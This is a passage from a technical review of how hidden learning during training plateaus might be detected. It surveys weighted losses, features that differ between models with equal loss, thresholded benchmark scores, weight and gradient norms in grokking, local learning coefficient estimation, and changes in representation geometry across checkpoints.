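The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. The first holds the weights fixed and chooses the α and β that best reproduce the known scores of a set of models. The second holds α and β fixed and adjusts the added layer by gradient descent to reduce the remaining error. In one test, the researchers fitted the weights on 550 benchmark examples, using the smaller members of several published model families, and predicted the scores of larger members. They report mean squared errors of around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 3 percentage points.

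This supports the idea that the ordinary average gives too little weight to the tokens that matter for a task. However, the weighted loss can only be fitted to a benchmark on which many models already have scores. This seriously limits it as a monitor, because a developer could not use it to notice an ability nobody had thought to test. The added layer may also have far more parameters than there are models to fit it to, so a good fit to the smaller models is weak evidence without the test on larger ones.

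### Equal predictions from different features

Two models can also differ even if they have equal loss on every token. Models with the lowest possible loss all give exactly the right probabilities in every context that occurs in their data, so they make the same predictions there. Their internal features can still differ, and so can their performance after further training.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied models close to this limit. They generated text from three sources whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. These were a random grammar (3.196 nats); a hidden Markov model, which moves between unobserved states and produces a token from each (3.758 nats); and the language model OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens (1.865 nats). They trained networks to fill in a masked token, then measured how well the networks'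 features supported a different task, such as identifying the hidden state or the grammatical category behind part of a sentence. Most of the results below come from linear probes.

| Comparison at nearly equal pretraining loss | Source of the text | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Later instead of earlier checkpoint, after the loss had converged | Grammar | 1.6 |
| Later instead of earlier checkpoint, after the loss had converged | Hidden Markov model | 4.0 |
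| Larger instead of smaller model | Grammar | 6.9 |
| Larger instead of smaller model | Hidden Markov model | 4.5 |
| Larger instead of smaller model | OPT | 2.0 |
| Ordinary instead of adversarial training | Grammar | 5.5 to 6.9 |

Adversarial training here adds an objective designed to worsen performance on the later task without raising the pretraining loss. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.204 nats and the adversarial one 3.206, but on one task the probe's accuracy fell from 49.2 to 42.3 percent. A probe fitted to the exact token probabilities, as if they were a network's features, reached only 39.7 percent, although no model can have a lower pretraining loss than those probabilities give. An ordinary network's features therefore contain useful information in a more accessible form than its predictions do.

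The first two rows of the table are the most relevant to plateaus because they compare checkpoints from a single run. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to noise in training. When the text is ambiguous, the gradient from a single batch is not zero even when the average loss is at its minimum, so the weights keep moving among solutions with the same loss. They prove, for a simplified version of training, that the weights drift towards solutions where the loss curves less sharply.

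The two gains are modest. The error bars plotted for the grammar data come from refitting the probe with five random seeds, so they don't show how much the result would vary across pretraining runs. The models were also much closer to their minimum loss than language models usually are. The ordinary model's loss was within 0.008 nats of the minimum for its data. The higher of Ajroldi and colleagues' two estimates puts the minimum for natural text near 1.42 nats. If that is right, a language model with a loss of 2 nats is still about 0.58 nats above it.

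The results do not contradict those of Du and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. How well a model answers a prompt depends on its predictions, and the loss measures how good those are on average. Performance after fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task, depends more on which features the model has available.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in language models trained on real text. They pretrained five groups of models, varying the weight decay within each group (the usual value is 0.1), and then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems with worked solutions.

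| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest held-out loss | Weight decay with the best fine-tuned results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The conflict is clearest in the last group. Increasing the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the held-out loss from 2.6088 to 2.6208 nats (0.5 percent), and a weight decay of 1.0 raised it to 2.7064 nats (3.7 percent). Both models still performed noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with a weight decay of 0.1, so choosing by pretraining loss would have meant choosing the worst of the three. However, Han and colleagues took the model with a weight decay of 0.1 from an earlier project and trained the other two themselves,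 so the models may differ in more than weight decay.

Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning. Linear probes recovered a text's topic and sentiment more accurately from models with higher weight decay. This fits the idea that fine-tuning starts from more usable features in those models, but the researchers note that the evidence for this is only correlational.

Loss can also keep falling while the features a model learns become less useful. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained networks to fill in masked symbols in molecules written as strings, then used the networks to predict chemical and biological properties in 36 tasks. Lower loss usually went with better predictions across models of different sizes, but often not within a single training run.

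That run trained a model with 4.87 million parameters for four passes through 42.4 billion tokens. The loss decreased throughout, but performance after fine-tuning leveled off early and linear probe accuracy tended to decline. On 26 of the 36 tasks, probe results were worse at lower loss. Average performance peaked before the end of the first pass.

The model's loss on the molecules used in the property tasks also kept falling, so unfamiliar molecules did not cause the decline. Sagawa and Kojima suggest that the model became too specialized in predicting masked symbols. Its small size may have made this worse. By the end of the first pass it had seen about 8,700 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 140 in the experiments on weight decay. The researchers did not follow larger models through training in the same way, so it is unclear whether the decline would be as common in them.

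### Thresholded scores and sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, even though the loss declines smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose argument Du and colleagues discuss, attribute such jumps to how researchers score the tasks. As with whole-word scoring, an answer may count only if every token is correct, so the effect is larger for long answers. In a 50-token solution to a math problem, raising the probability of each correct token from 0.90 to 0.98 increases the chance of a fully correct solution from 0.5 percent to 36 percent, while the loss per token falls only from 0.105 to 0.020 nats. Multiple-choice questions also have a threshold, because a model gets credit only if it ranks the correct answer first.

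Du and colleagues tested this argument on MMLU, C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On all four, models of all three sizes performed at chance level until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The researchers also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gives to the correct choice and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others.

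The probability of the correct choice also stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not be progress on the task. A simple calculation supports this. A model that picks one of four answers at random and gives it a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.25 has a better score, 0.75, but is no better at identifying the correct answer. The average probability of the correct choice is 0.25 for both models, so it is the more informative measure here.

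The bend on MMLU and C-Eval is therefore not just a result of thresholded scoring. Relevant abilities may still have improved before the bend, since a continuous score can be as insensitive to intermediate steps as a thresholded one. MMLU, for example, usually requires a model to reply with the letter of an answer, so the model has to know the answer and match it to the right letter. Knowing the answer would not raise the probability of the correct letter until the model could do the matching, just as knowing the carry doesn't help a model that lacks an operand bit.

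For the math problems, Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation remains plausible, because the continuous measures covered only the exam questions. Qin and colleagues used the loss on reference answers to score several tasks, including GSM8K. The average over those tasks improved along a single curve, even though the models were too small to solve more than a few GSM8K problems. Some of the improvement may come from predicting the wording of the solutions rather than the calculations. Still, one would expect this pattern if models improve gradually while their scores for complete solutions stay near zero.

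Some tasks remain unpredictable even with better measures. Lourie and colleagues cite Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), which found that as few as 39 percent of downstream tasks scaled reliably. They also cite tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance first falls and then rises. Such irregular scaling is not in itself evidence that models with equal loss have different capabilities, because a score could fall and then rise as the loss decreases and still be the same for every model at a given loss. But on such a task, extending the curve from higher losses could not predict the score at a lower one.

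### A claimed transition across model sizes

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims that the loss also misses an abrupt change in how capabilities relate to one another. The study's main comparison is between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions. For each pair of consecutive model sizes in a family, Amin calculates

g = (change in TruthfulQA score) / (change in HellaSwag score).

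In most of the families, g is negative among the smaller models and positive among the larger ones. For Pythia, Amin puts the sign change at 3.5 billion parameters, although the held-out losses of all the Pythia models follow one smooth power law.

The Pythia result rests on eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which provide only seven values of g. Only two of the models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, are above the supposed transition. The 95 percent confidence interval for the transition runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, past the largest model, so the sign may not change within the family. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores across all eight models. If TruthfulQA scores fall almost in a straight line as HellaSwag scores rise, a reversal within that range is unlikely.

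The full study covers 63 models from 16 families, which makes a reversal somewhat more credible in general. But many families are small, with only three models for Falcon and four for GPT-Neo. The estimated size at the transition also varies widely, from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Amin treats OLMo as independent confirmation because its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1 percent between 1 and 7 billion parameters while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points. But the formula that predicted a transition there had been calibrated on OLMo's own scores.

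A plot of TruthfulQA scores alone would show the same reversal, contrary to Amin's claim that no single benchmark reveals it. HellaSwag scores normally rise with model size, and when they do, the sign of g depends only on whether the TruthfulQA score rises or falls.

The Pythia results do not show that models with equal loss differ in capability, because each Pythia model has a different loss. TruthfulQA scores could fall and then rise as models grow even if every model lay on a single curve of score against loss. The study also compares only finished models, so it cannot show when anything changed during training.

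### Comparing models and monitoring one run

Even when loss and scores match closely across models, scores can change within a run without the loss showing it. Suppose that the scores of many models are spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent and have a correlation of −0.99 with the loss. The scores would still scatter around the best straight line with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues measured gains of 1.6 and 4.0 points after the loss had converged, or about 1 and 2.5 of these standard deviations. A gain of that size in one run would hardly affect the correlation.

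A plot of scores against loss can also hide changes during a plateau, because it does not show time. Suppose a run's loss falls from 2.000 to 1.995 nats over 100 billion tokens while its score on a task rises steadily from 40 to 43 percent. If the horizontal axis covers losses from 1.8 to 2.6 nats, the checkpoints form an almost vertical stack that looks like random scatter around the curve. A plot of the same scores against training steps would show a steady rise. With checkpoints every 43 billion tokens, as in Du and colleagues' experiment, either plot would have only two or three points for this stretch.

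A model's features could change while its loss and scores stay the same. In Naidu and colleagues' addition experiments, the carry became readable before the answers improved, so accuracy would have been as flat as the loss. Two checkpoints from that period can have the same loss and score, although one is closer to mastering the task. One way to check is to fine-tune both on the task for the same number of steps. The later checkpoint should learn faster if its new features are useful.

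## Weight norms and other measures taken from the weights

Fine-tuning two checkpoints to see which learns faster takes extra training and a task chosen in advance. Several other measures come from the weights. The simplest is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights, so two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Developers can compute it for any checkpoint without running the model or using any data. This makes it convenient, but it would be a useful sign of hidden learning only if its changes had a consistent meaning.

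### Why generalization might lower the norm

In *Omnigrok*'s account of grokking, weight decay slowly shrinks the weights after the network has fitted its training data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues more specifically that the weights then move among solutions with zero training loss, in whichever direction lowers the norm fastest. It illustrates this with a linear model that learns to add three numbers.

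In a minimal version, the model computes w₁a + w₂b + w₃c, and its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit this example. The weights (3, 0, 0) have a norm of 3 and give 6 instead of 8 for the held-out sum 2 + 5 + 1. The smallest weights that fit are (1, 1, 1), which have a norm of 1.73 and give the correct sum for any three numbers. Weak weight decay moves the model from the first solution towards the second while the training loss stays close to zero.

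The smallest solution is correct here only because the task is addition. If the task were to triple the first number, the same training example would still be valid and the norm would fall in the same way, but the model would be moving away from the right answer.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the solution with the smaller weight norm is often the one that generalizes. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10 to reach a certain level of confidence, and a generalizing circuit needs only 5. Their training losses are equal, but a weight-decay penalty of half the squared norm is 50 for the first and 12.5 for the second. Training can therefore lower the sum of loss and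 penalty by shifting weight to the generalizing circuit. If the network learns that circuit more slowly, the result is grokking.

A memorizing circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every new example. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random labels, which a network can only memorize. The weight norm needed for a given logit increased with the number of examples, but it did not increase in networks that had learned the general method for modular addition.

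The theory also implies a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient than generalizing. When the researchers continued training networks that had already generalized on small enough subsets of the data, held-out accuracy fell from 100 percent to near zero. The critical size was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. The researchers had predicted both results, which makes them better evidence for the theory than the shape of a norm curve.

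### Measuring the norm and holding it fixed

*Omnigrok* includes a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113. Its norm rose during memorization, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its starting value as held-out accuracy improved. With weaker weight decay, generalization took longer in roughly inverse proportion. This is what one would expect if weight decay γ alone shrank the norm from w₀ to some lower value w₁, which would take a time of

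t = ln(w₀/w₁) / γ.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the weight norm fell between memorization and generalization in all 14 of its tracked runs with delayed generalization, typically to 42 percent of its value at memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict when a run would generalize, but runs whose norm fell faster generalized sooner.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a network without normalization layers learned addition modulo 59. It reached 90 percent held-out accuracy at a weight norm of 54.8 to 56.4, whether it trained on 30 or 65 percent of the pairs. However, this norm was about 49 with three times the weight decay and 63 with 0.3 times the weight decay, and it increased with the modulus. A developer would need earlier runs of the same kind to know which value to watch for.

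Truong and colleagues then held the norm fixed by rescaling all the weights after every update, starting after memorization.

| Fixed norm | Norm relative to the free run | Median steps to 90% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network could generalize at every norm in the table, so none of these values is a threshold. A higher norm slowed generalization, and each of the first two increases roughly tripled the time it took. The last median is slightly too low because a few runs had not finished by the 30,000-step limit. In all these runs the norm stayed flat while the network learned to generalize, so a flat norm is no better than a flat loss as evidence that learning has stopped.

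The effect nearly disappeared in an attention model with layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. The scale of the weights before such a layer barely affects the output. Fixing the norm of any one group of weights at most doubled the delay. Most language models use such normalization, so their total weight norm is hard to interpret. The norm of the output layer alone, which still sets the size of the logits, was nearly constant at the moment of generalization.

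Even without that complication, the norm can fail to reveal a transition in generalization. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared networks that generalized in visibly different ways and found that their norm curves largely overlapped and declined smoothly through the transitions.

### Generalization with a growing norm

Grokking can also occur while the weight norm rises. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports this for a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it for modular addition and subtraction. Varma and colleagues concede that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits to some extent.

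*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) tested the role of the norm more directly. It added a training objective that encouraged representations matching the structure of the task. This objective raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet the fastest run with it generalized 2.75 times sooner than the same run without it. The study then trained without the objective, using the same starting weights and data, but forced the norm to change as it had in the runs with the objective. None of these 15 runs generalized, so the norm did not produce the speedup.

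Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found one reason weight decay often seems necessary. After a network has fitted its data, it can keep lowering the training loss by making its logits larger. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the correct logit is 8 higher than each of the others. Doubling every logit lowers the loss from 0.037 to 0.000013 nats without changing any answer.

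Eventually the computer's arithmetic can no longer represent the difference. In standard 32-bit precision, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct logit leads by more than about 16, the exponentials of the others can vanish from the softmax sum. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer are then exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their runs without weight decay, improvement on held-out data stopped when the collapse began. Using 64-bit precision raised the limit to a lead of about 36 and postponed the collapse.

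They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

With this change, networks generalized on modular arithmetic and sparse parity without weight decay, while their weight norms rose substantially. A training loss of exactly zero can therefore mean that learning really has stopped, for a numerical reason. Developers can check for this by counting the affected examples.

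### The same function with a different norm

The norm has no fixed meaning partly because a network can compute the same function with different weights. Take a network with one ReLU neuron,

f(x) = a × max(0, wx),

where w = 3 and a = 4. Doubling w and halving a gives w = 6 and a = 2. The neuron's activation is now twice as large for every input, but the output layer multiplies it by half as much, so every prediction is the same. The norm has risen from 5 to 6.32. In a full layer of ReLU neurons, the same change works if the biases of the first layer are doubled too.

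This freedom, known as rescaling symmetry, means the same function can have an arbitrarily large norm. With w = 300 and a = 0.04, for example, the norm is 300. The smallest norm for this function is 4.90, with both weights at 3.46. Weight decay pushes the weights toward this balance, so part of a drop in the norm may come from balancing the layers, without any change in what the network computes. Logging each layer's norm separately makes this easier to spot, because one layer's norm will fall while another's rises.

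### Gradients and the size of updates

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. Most training code already computes the gradient, so tracking its norm adds almost no computation. Like the weight norm, the gradient norm depends on how scale is divided between the layers. In the one-neuron network with x = 1, the slopes of the output with respect to w and a are 4 and 3, so the gradient norm is 5. After the rescaling, the slopes are 2 and 6 and the norm is 6.32, although the function has not changed.

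Noise from the random choice of batches is a more practical problem. If the average gradient has a length of 0.1 and the noise has a typical length of 1, the batch gradient has a typical length of about 1.005, compared with 1.000 if there were nothing left to learn. A large gradient norm late in training is therefore weak evidence that the model is still improving. A small norm does not rule out learning, since a model can change slowly during a plateau and faster later, as in sparse parity.

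The size of an update is how far the weights move in one step. In plain gradient descent it is the gradient norm multiplied by the learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so their updates can stay large even when the gradients are tiny.

Large updates can produce little net change in the weights. If each of 10,000 steps has a length of 0.01, the weights travel a total distance of 100. They end up 100 from where they started if every step points the same way, but only about 1 away if the directions are random. Comparing the distance between two checkpoints with the total distance traveled between them helps distinguish steady movement from steps that mostly cancel out.

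Steady movement may not be useful learning either. Prieto and colleagues measured how closely the updates pointed along the direction that only enlarges the logits. After the network had fitted its data, the cosine of the angle between them reached 0.9 in the output layers, which leaves only 19 percent of the squared length of the update for anything else. They then removed the part of the gradient g that lies along the weights w:

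g′ = g − [(w·g) / ‖w‖²] w.

With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 percent held-out accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. The removed movement had been lowering the training loss while delaying generalization. A developer could track the same cosine during training, but scaling up all the weights scales the logits exactly only in some architectures, such as ReLU networks without biases.

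The ratio of update length to weight norm may matter more than either number alone, because the same step changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that this ratio, the effective learning rate, drives grokking, and shows that raising it can trigger generalization at chosen points in training.

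The results of Truong and colleagues suggest that the ratio does not fully explain the delay. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, while lowering the norm by 35 percent shortened it by a factor of 19. If only the ratio mattered, the change in learning rate should have had the larger effect. But their network had no normalization layers, so changing its norm also changed the size of its logits.

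### The local learning coefficient

A measure unaffected by rescaling has to describe the function around the current weights and not the size of the weights. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is an attempt at this. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. It describes how quickly the set of nearly-as-good weights around a solution shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller. The volume V of this set behaves as

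V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number that is often 1, and λ is the LLC.

Suppose a model has one weight, u, and the loss rises as u². If the loss may rise by at most ε = 0.01, u can range from −0.1 to 0.1. Cutting ε by a factor of 100, to 0.0001, shrinks that range by a factor of 10, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as u⁴ instead, the same cut shrinks the range by a factor of only 3.16, so λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The contributions of independent weights add up, so the LLC is roughly half the number of directions that the data constrain. Multiplying the loss by 100 would make it rise more steeply but wouldn't change λ.

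*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates, such as doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's, leave the LLC unchanged. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, in that fewer directions in weight space affect the loss.

The theory also gives a reason to track the LLC on a plateau. In Bayesian inference with n examples, the solutions that dominate are approximately those with the lowest value of

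n × loss + λ × log n.

Bayesian inference favors the solution with the lower λ when two solutions have equal loss, and a change from one to the other would not show in the loss curve. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so whether real training follows this rule is an empirical question.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator instead draws random weights near a checkpoint w* and measures how much higher their loss is on average:

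λ̂ = nβ × [average loss of the draws − loss at w*].

The draws come from a distribution that favors low loss and closeness to the checkpoint:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

γ controls how strongly the draws are held near w*, and the inverse temperature β controls how strongly they favor low loss. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the theoretical choice β = 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 nats gives an estimate of about 72.

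To obtain the draws, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes many small steps starting from the checkpoint. Each step combines a move along the gradient towards lower loss, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. If the valley is narrow in many directions, the noise keeps pushing the weights up its sides and the average loss is high. The average is lower when many directions are flat, because the weights can move along them without raising the loss.

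For a direction in which the loss rises as ½hu², where h is the curvature, the estimate works out as

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

When γ is small, this is close to the correct 1/2 whatever the curvature. But if nβ is 1,000 and γ is 100, a direction with h = 10 counts as 0.495, one with h = 0.1 as 0.25, and one with h = 0.001 as 0.005. Lowering γ to 1 raises the last two to 0.495 and 0.25, although the checkpoint is the same. The estimate therefore depends on settings that are not part of the LLC's definition. Unlike the exact LLC, it can also change when the weights are rescaled, because γ acts on distances between raw weights.

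### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small models. They smoothed the LLC curve, divided training into stages at the points where the curve was level, and looked for changes in the model within each stage. The first model was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters.

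| Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads in the first layer focus on the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Heads in the second layer complete a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences |
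| After 17,000 | None |

The LLC fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler in some respect before it acquired the new ability. Hoogland and colleagues do not know what was simplified. They also found, using a separate measurement of how the heads' weights combine rather than the LLC, that the heads involved had begun to share information in the second stage, before outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

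The second model, with about 50,000 parameters, was given example input-output pairs from a linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. From then until step 320,000, the LLC fell sharply, many weights in the last normalization layer went to zero, and predictions got worse for unusually large inputs. Performance on typical inputs kept improving, so the average loss did not reveal this decline. Common statistics of the Hessian did not clearly show the stage boundaries either.

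Unlike the restricted loss for modular addition, the LLC can be measured without knowing the mechanism in advance. Someone still has to find out what changed, and the evidence for that step is the weakest. The researchers divided the runs into stages before looking for changes, and with enough measurements, something will change in almost any interval. They found no significant change in the last stage of either model. Other random seeds gave similar stages, so the boundaries are less likely to be noise, but the link between the LLC and the model's development is correlational.

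The theory also assumes a local minimum, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one. The sampler may then find points with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by pulling the samples toward the checkpoint, but a strong pull also suppresses the contribution of directions in which the loss rises slowly.

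### Larger models, calibration and cost

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that LLC estimates can distinguish models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar. To calibrate these estimates, researchers need networks whose true LLC is known. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides networks whose LLC follows from a formula, although computing it for more general weights becomes a bottleneck as the networks grow. To estimate the LLC of transformers, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight.

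Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that researchers have since applied LLC methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. The paper's own tests on Pythia-1B raise doubts about what such estimates measure. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the neighborhood of the checkpoint. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, it determined the draws almost entirely.

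Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the draws to a region where predictions hardly change. They examined all 144 components of the model (attention heads and feed-forward layers) at 154 checkpoints. Inside this region, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, with higher-order terms typically adding about 0.03 percent at one intermediate setting. The estimate also never settled on a value. It grew about 16-fold when they raised the inverse temperature 100-fold at a fixed radius, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest. The estimate is not a count of anything definite, but it can still be used to compare checkpoints if every setting is the same.

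Ji and colleagues compared this geometry with the effect of removing each component while the model matched nested brackets. For components outside the mechanism that performs the task, changes in the estimate from the high-temperature setting correlated moderately with changes in that effect, with a median of 0.47. For the 26 components in the mechanism, the correlation was only 0.09. They explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which does not change a count of directions. At the final checkpoint, a separate LLC estimate ranked the components similarly to the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

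Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since every SGLD step requires a gradient. If one estimate took 1,000 steps at the training batch size, estimates for 154 checkpoints would need 154,000 steps, more than the 143,000 that Pythia-1B took to train. Using smaller batches or fewer checkpoints reduces the computation but makes the curve noisier or coarser, and finding suitable sampler settings requires further runs.

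## The geometry of internal representations across checkpoints

Weight norms and learning coefficients describe a model's weights. Researchers can also run every checkpoint on the same text, collect the activation vectors and measure how their arrangement changes. The simplest measures require no knowledge of what the model is learning. Others, such as probes and shared dictionaries of features, take more work but can show which features have appeared.

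### From activations to a spectrum

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran each checkpoint on 15,000 sequences of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. For each sequence, they kept the last layer's activation vector at the final token, the vector that the output layer uses to predict the next token. These vectors form the rows of an M × d matrix, where M is the number of sequences and d is the length of each vector. The text must be the same for every checkpoint, because different text would also change the matrix.

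Subtracting each column's mean then leaves a matrix that describes only how the vectors differ between texts. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Each direction has a singular value s, and the variance along it is s²/M. The list of these values is the spectrum.

Effective rank summarizes the spectrum as the approximate number of directions that the vectors use. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then

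effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the shares. For four directions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is 2.56. It would be 4 if the shares were equal, and 1 if one direction had a share of 1.

Studies apply this formula to different quantities. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, uses the singular values, while Li and colleagues use the variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. In the example, using variances gives shares of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and an effective rank of 1.33 instead of 2.56. Both studies call the result RankMe, but their values can't be compared.

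The decay exponent α describes how quickly the spectrum falls, and a larger α means that fewer directions account for most of the variance. If the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to i^−α, the spectrum is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. The tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance when α is 1, and a hundredth when α is 2. With 1,000 directions, the effective rank computed from the variances is about 180 when α is 1 and 5 when α is 2.

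### Three phases under a falling loss

Li and colleagues analyzed public checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. The effective rank fell, rose and fell again, while the loss decreased almost continuously.

| Phase | Effective rank | What changed in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly as the learning rate rises | The model produces repetitive text that ignores the context |
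| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | Falls again | Accuracy on trivia questions rises steeply |

To measure how closely a model follows phrase statistics, the researchers compared it with an n-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it. On the trivia questions, that run was at most five tokens in 89 percent of cases. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities increased during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end, and then leveled off or declined slightly.

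Accuracy on the trivia questions, which come from the TriviaQA dataset, improved mostly after this peak. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of long contexts. But trivia questions are usually only a sentence or two long, and answering them requires knowing facts, so the model may instead have been learning more facts.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both of the later phases. Across the checkpoints of a run, the correlation between accuracy and effective rank was between −0.62 and −0.89. Despite this correlation, accuracy rose both while the rank was rising and while it was falling, so a developer could not have used the direction of the change in rank to judge whether the model was getting better at science questions. The small published p-values also overstate the evidence, since neighboring checkpoints of one run are not independent.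 Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

The geometry changed through these phases while the loss fell smoothly, so they are not an example of learning during a plateau. The number of phases may not be fixed, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

Billa later reproduced the three phases in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) applied a different measure of dimension to Pythia-1.4B and also found a sharp drop, a recovery and a late decline. These results show that the pattern is robust to the choice of method, but they come from the same family of training runs that Li and colleagues used.

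*Logic Before Language* (2026) provides stronger support because it trained new models on up to 108.6 billion tokens. It reports changes consistent with the expansion and contraction, although their timing and size varied between layers. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained networks on time series. A network that started from random weights went through a collapse and then an expansion, while one that started from a trained language model seemed to skip the collapse, so the initial collapse may depend on starting from random weights.

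*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) used a different measure, an estimate of how much information representations carry about the inputs and outputs, and found less consistency across model sizes. A 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about its outputs and then discarded information about its inputs, but a 1-billion-parameter model behaved very differently. Li and colleagues had found their phases even in much smaller models.

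### What a change in rank can mean

An increase in effective rank can mean that the model has learned richer features. For example, if the vectors begin to vary along a new direction because the model now represents verb tense, the spectrum spreads out and the rank rises.

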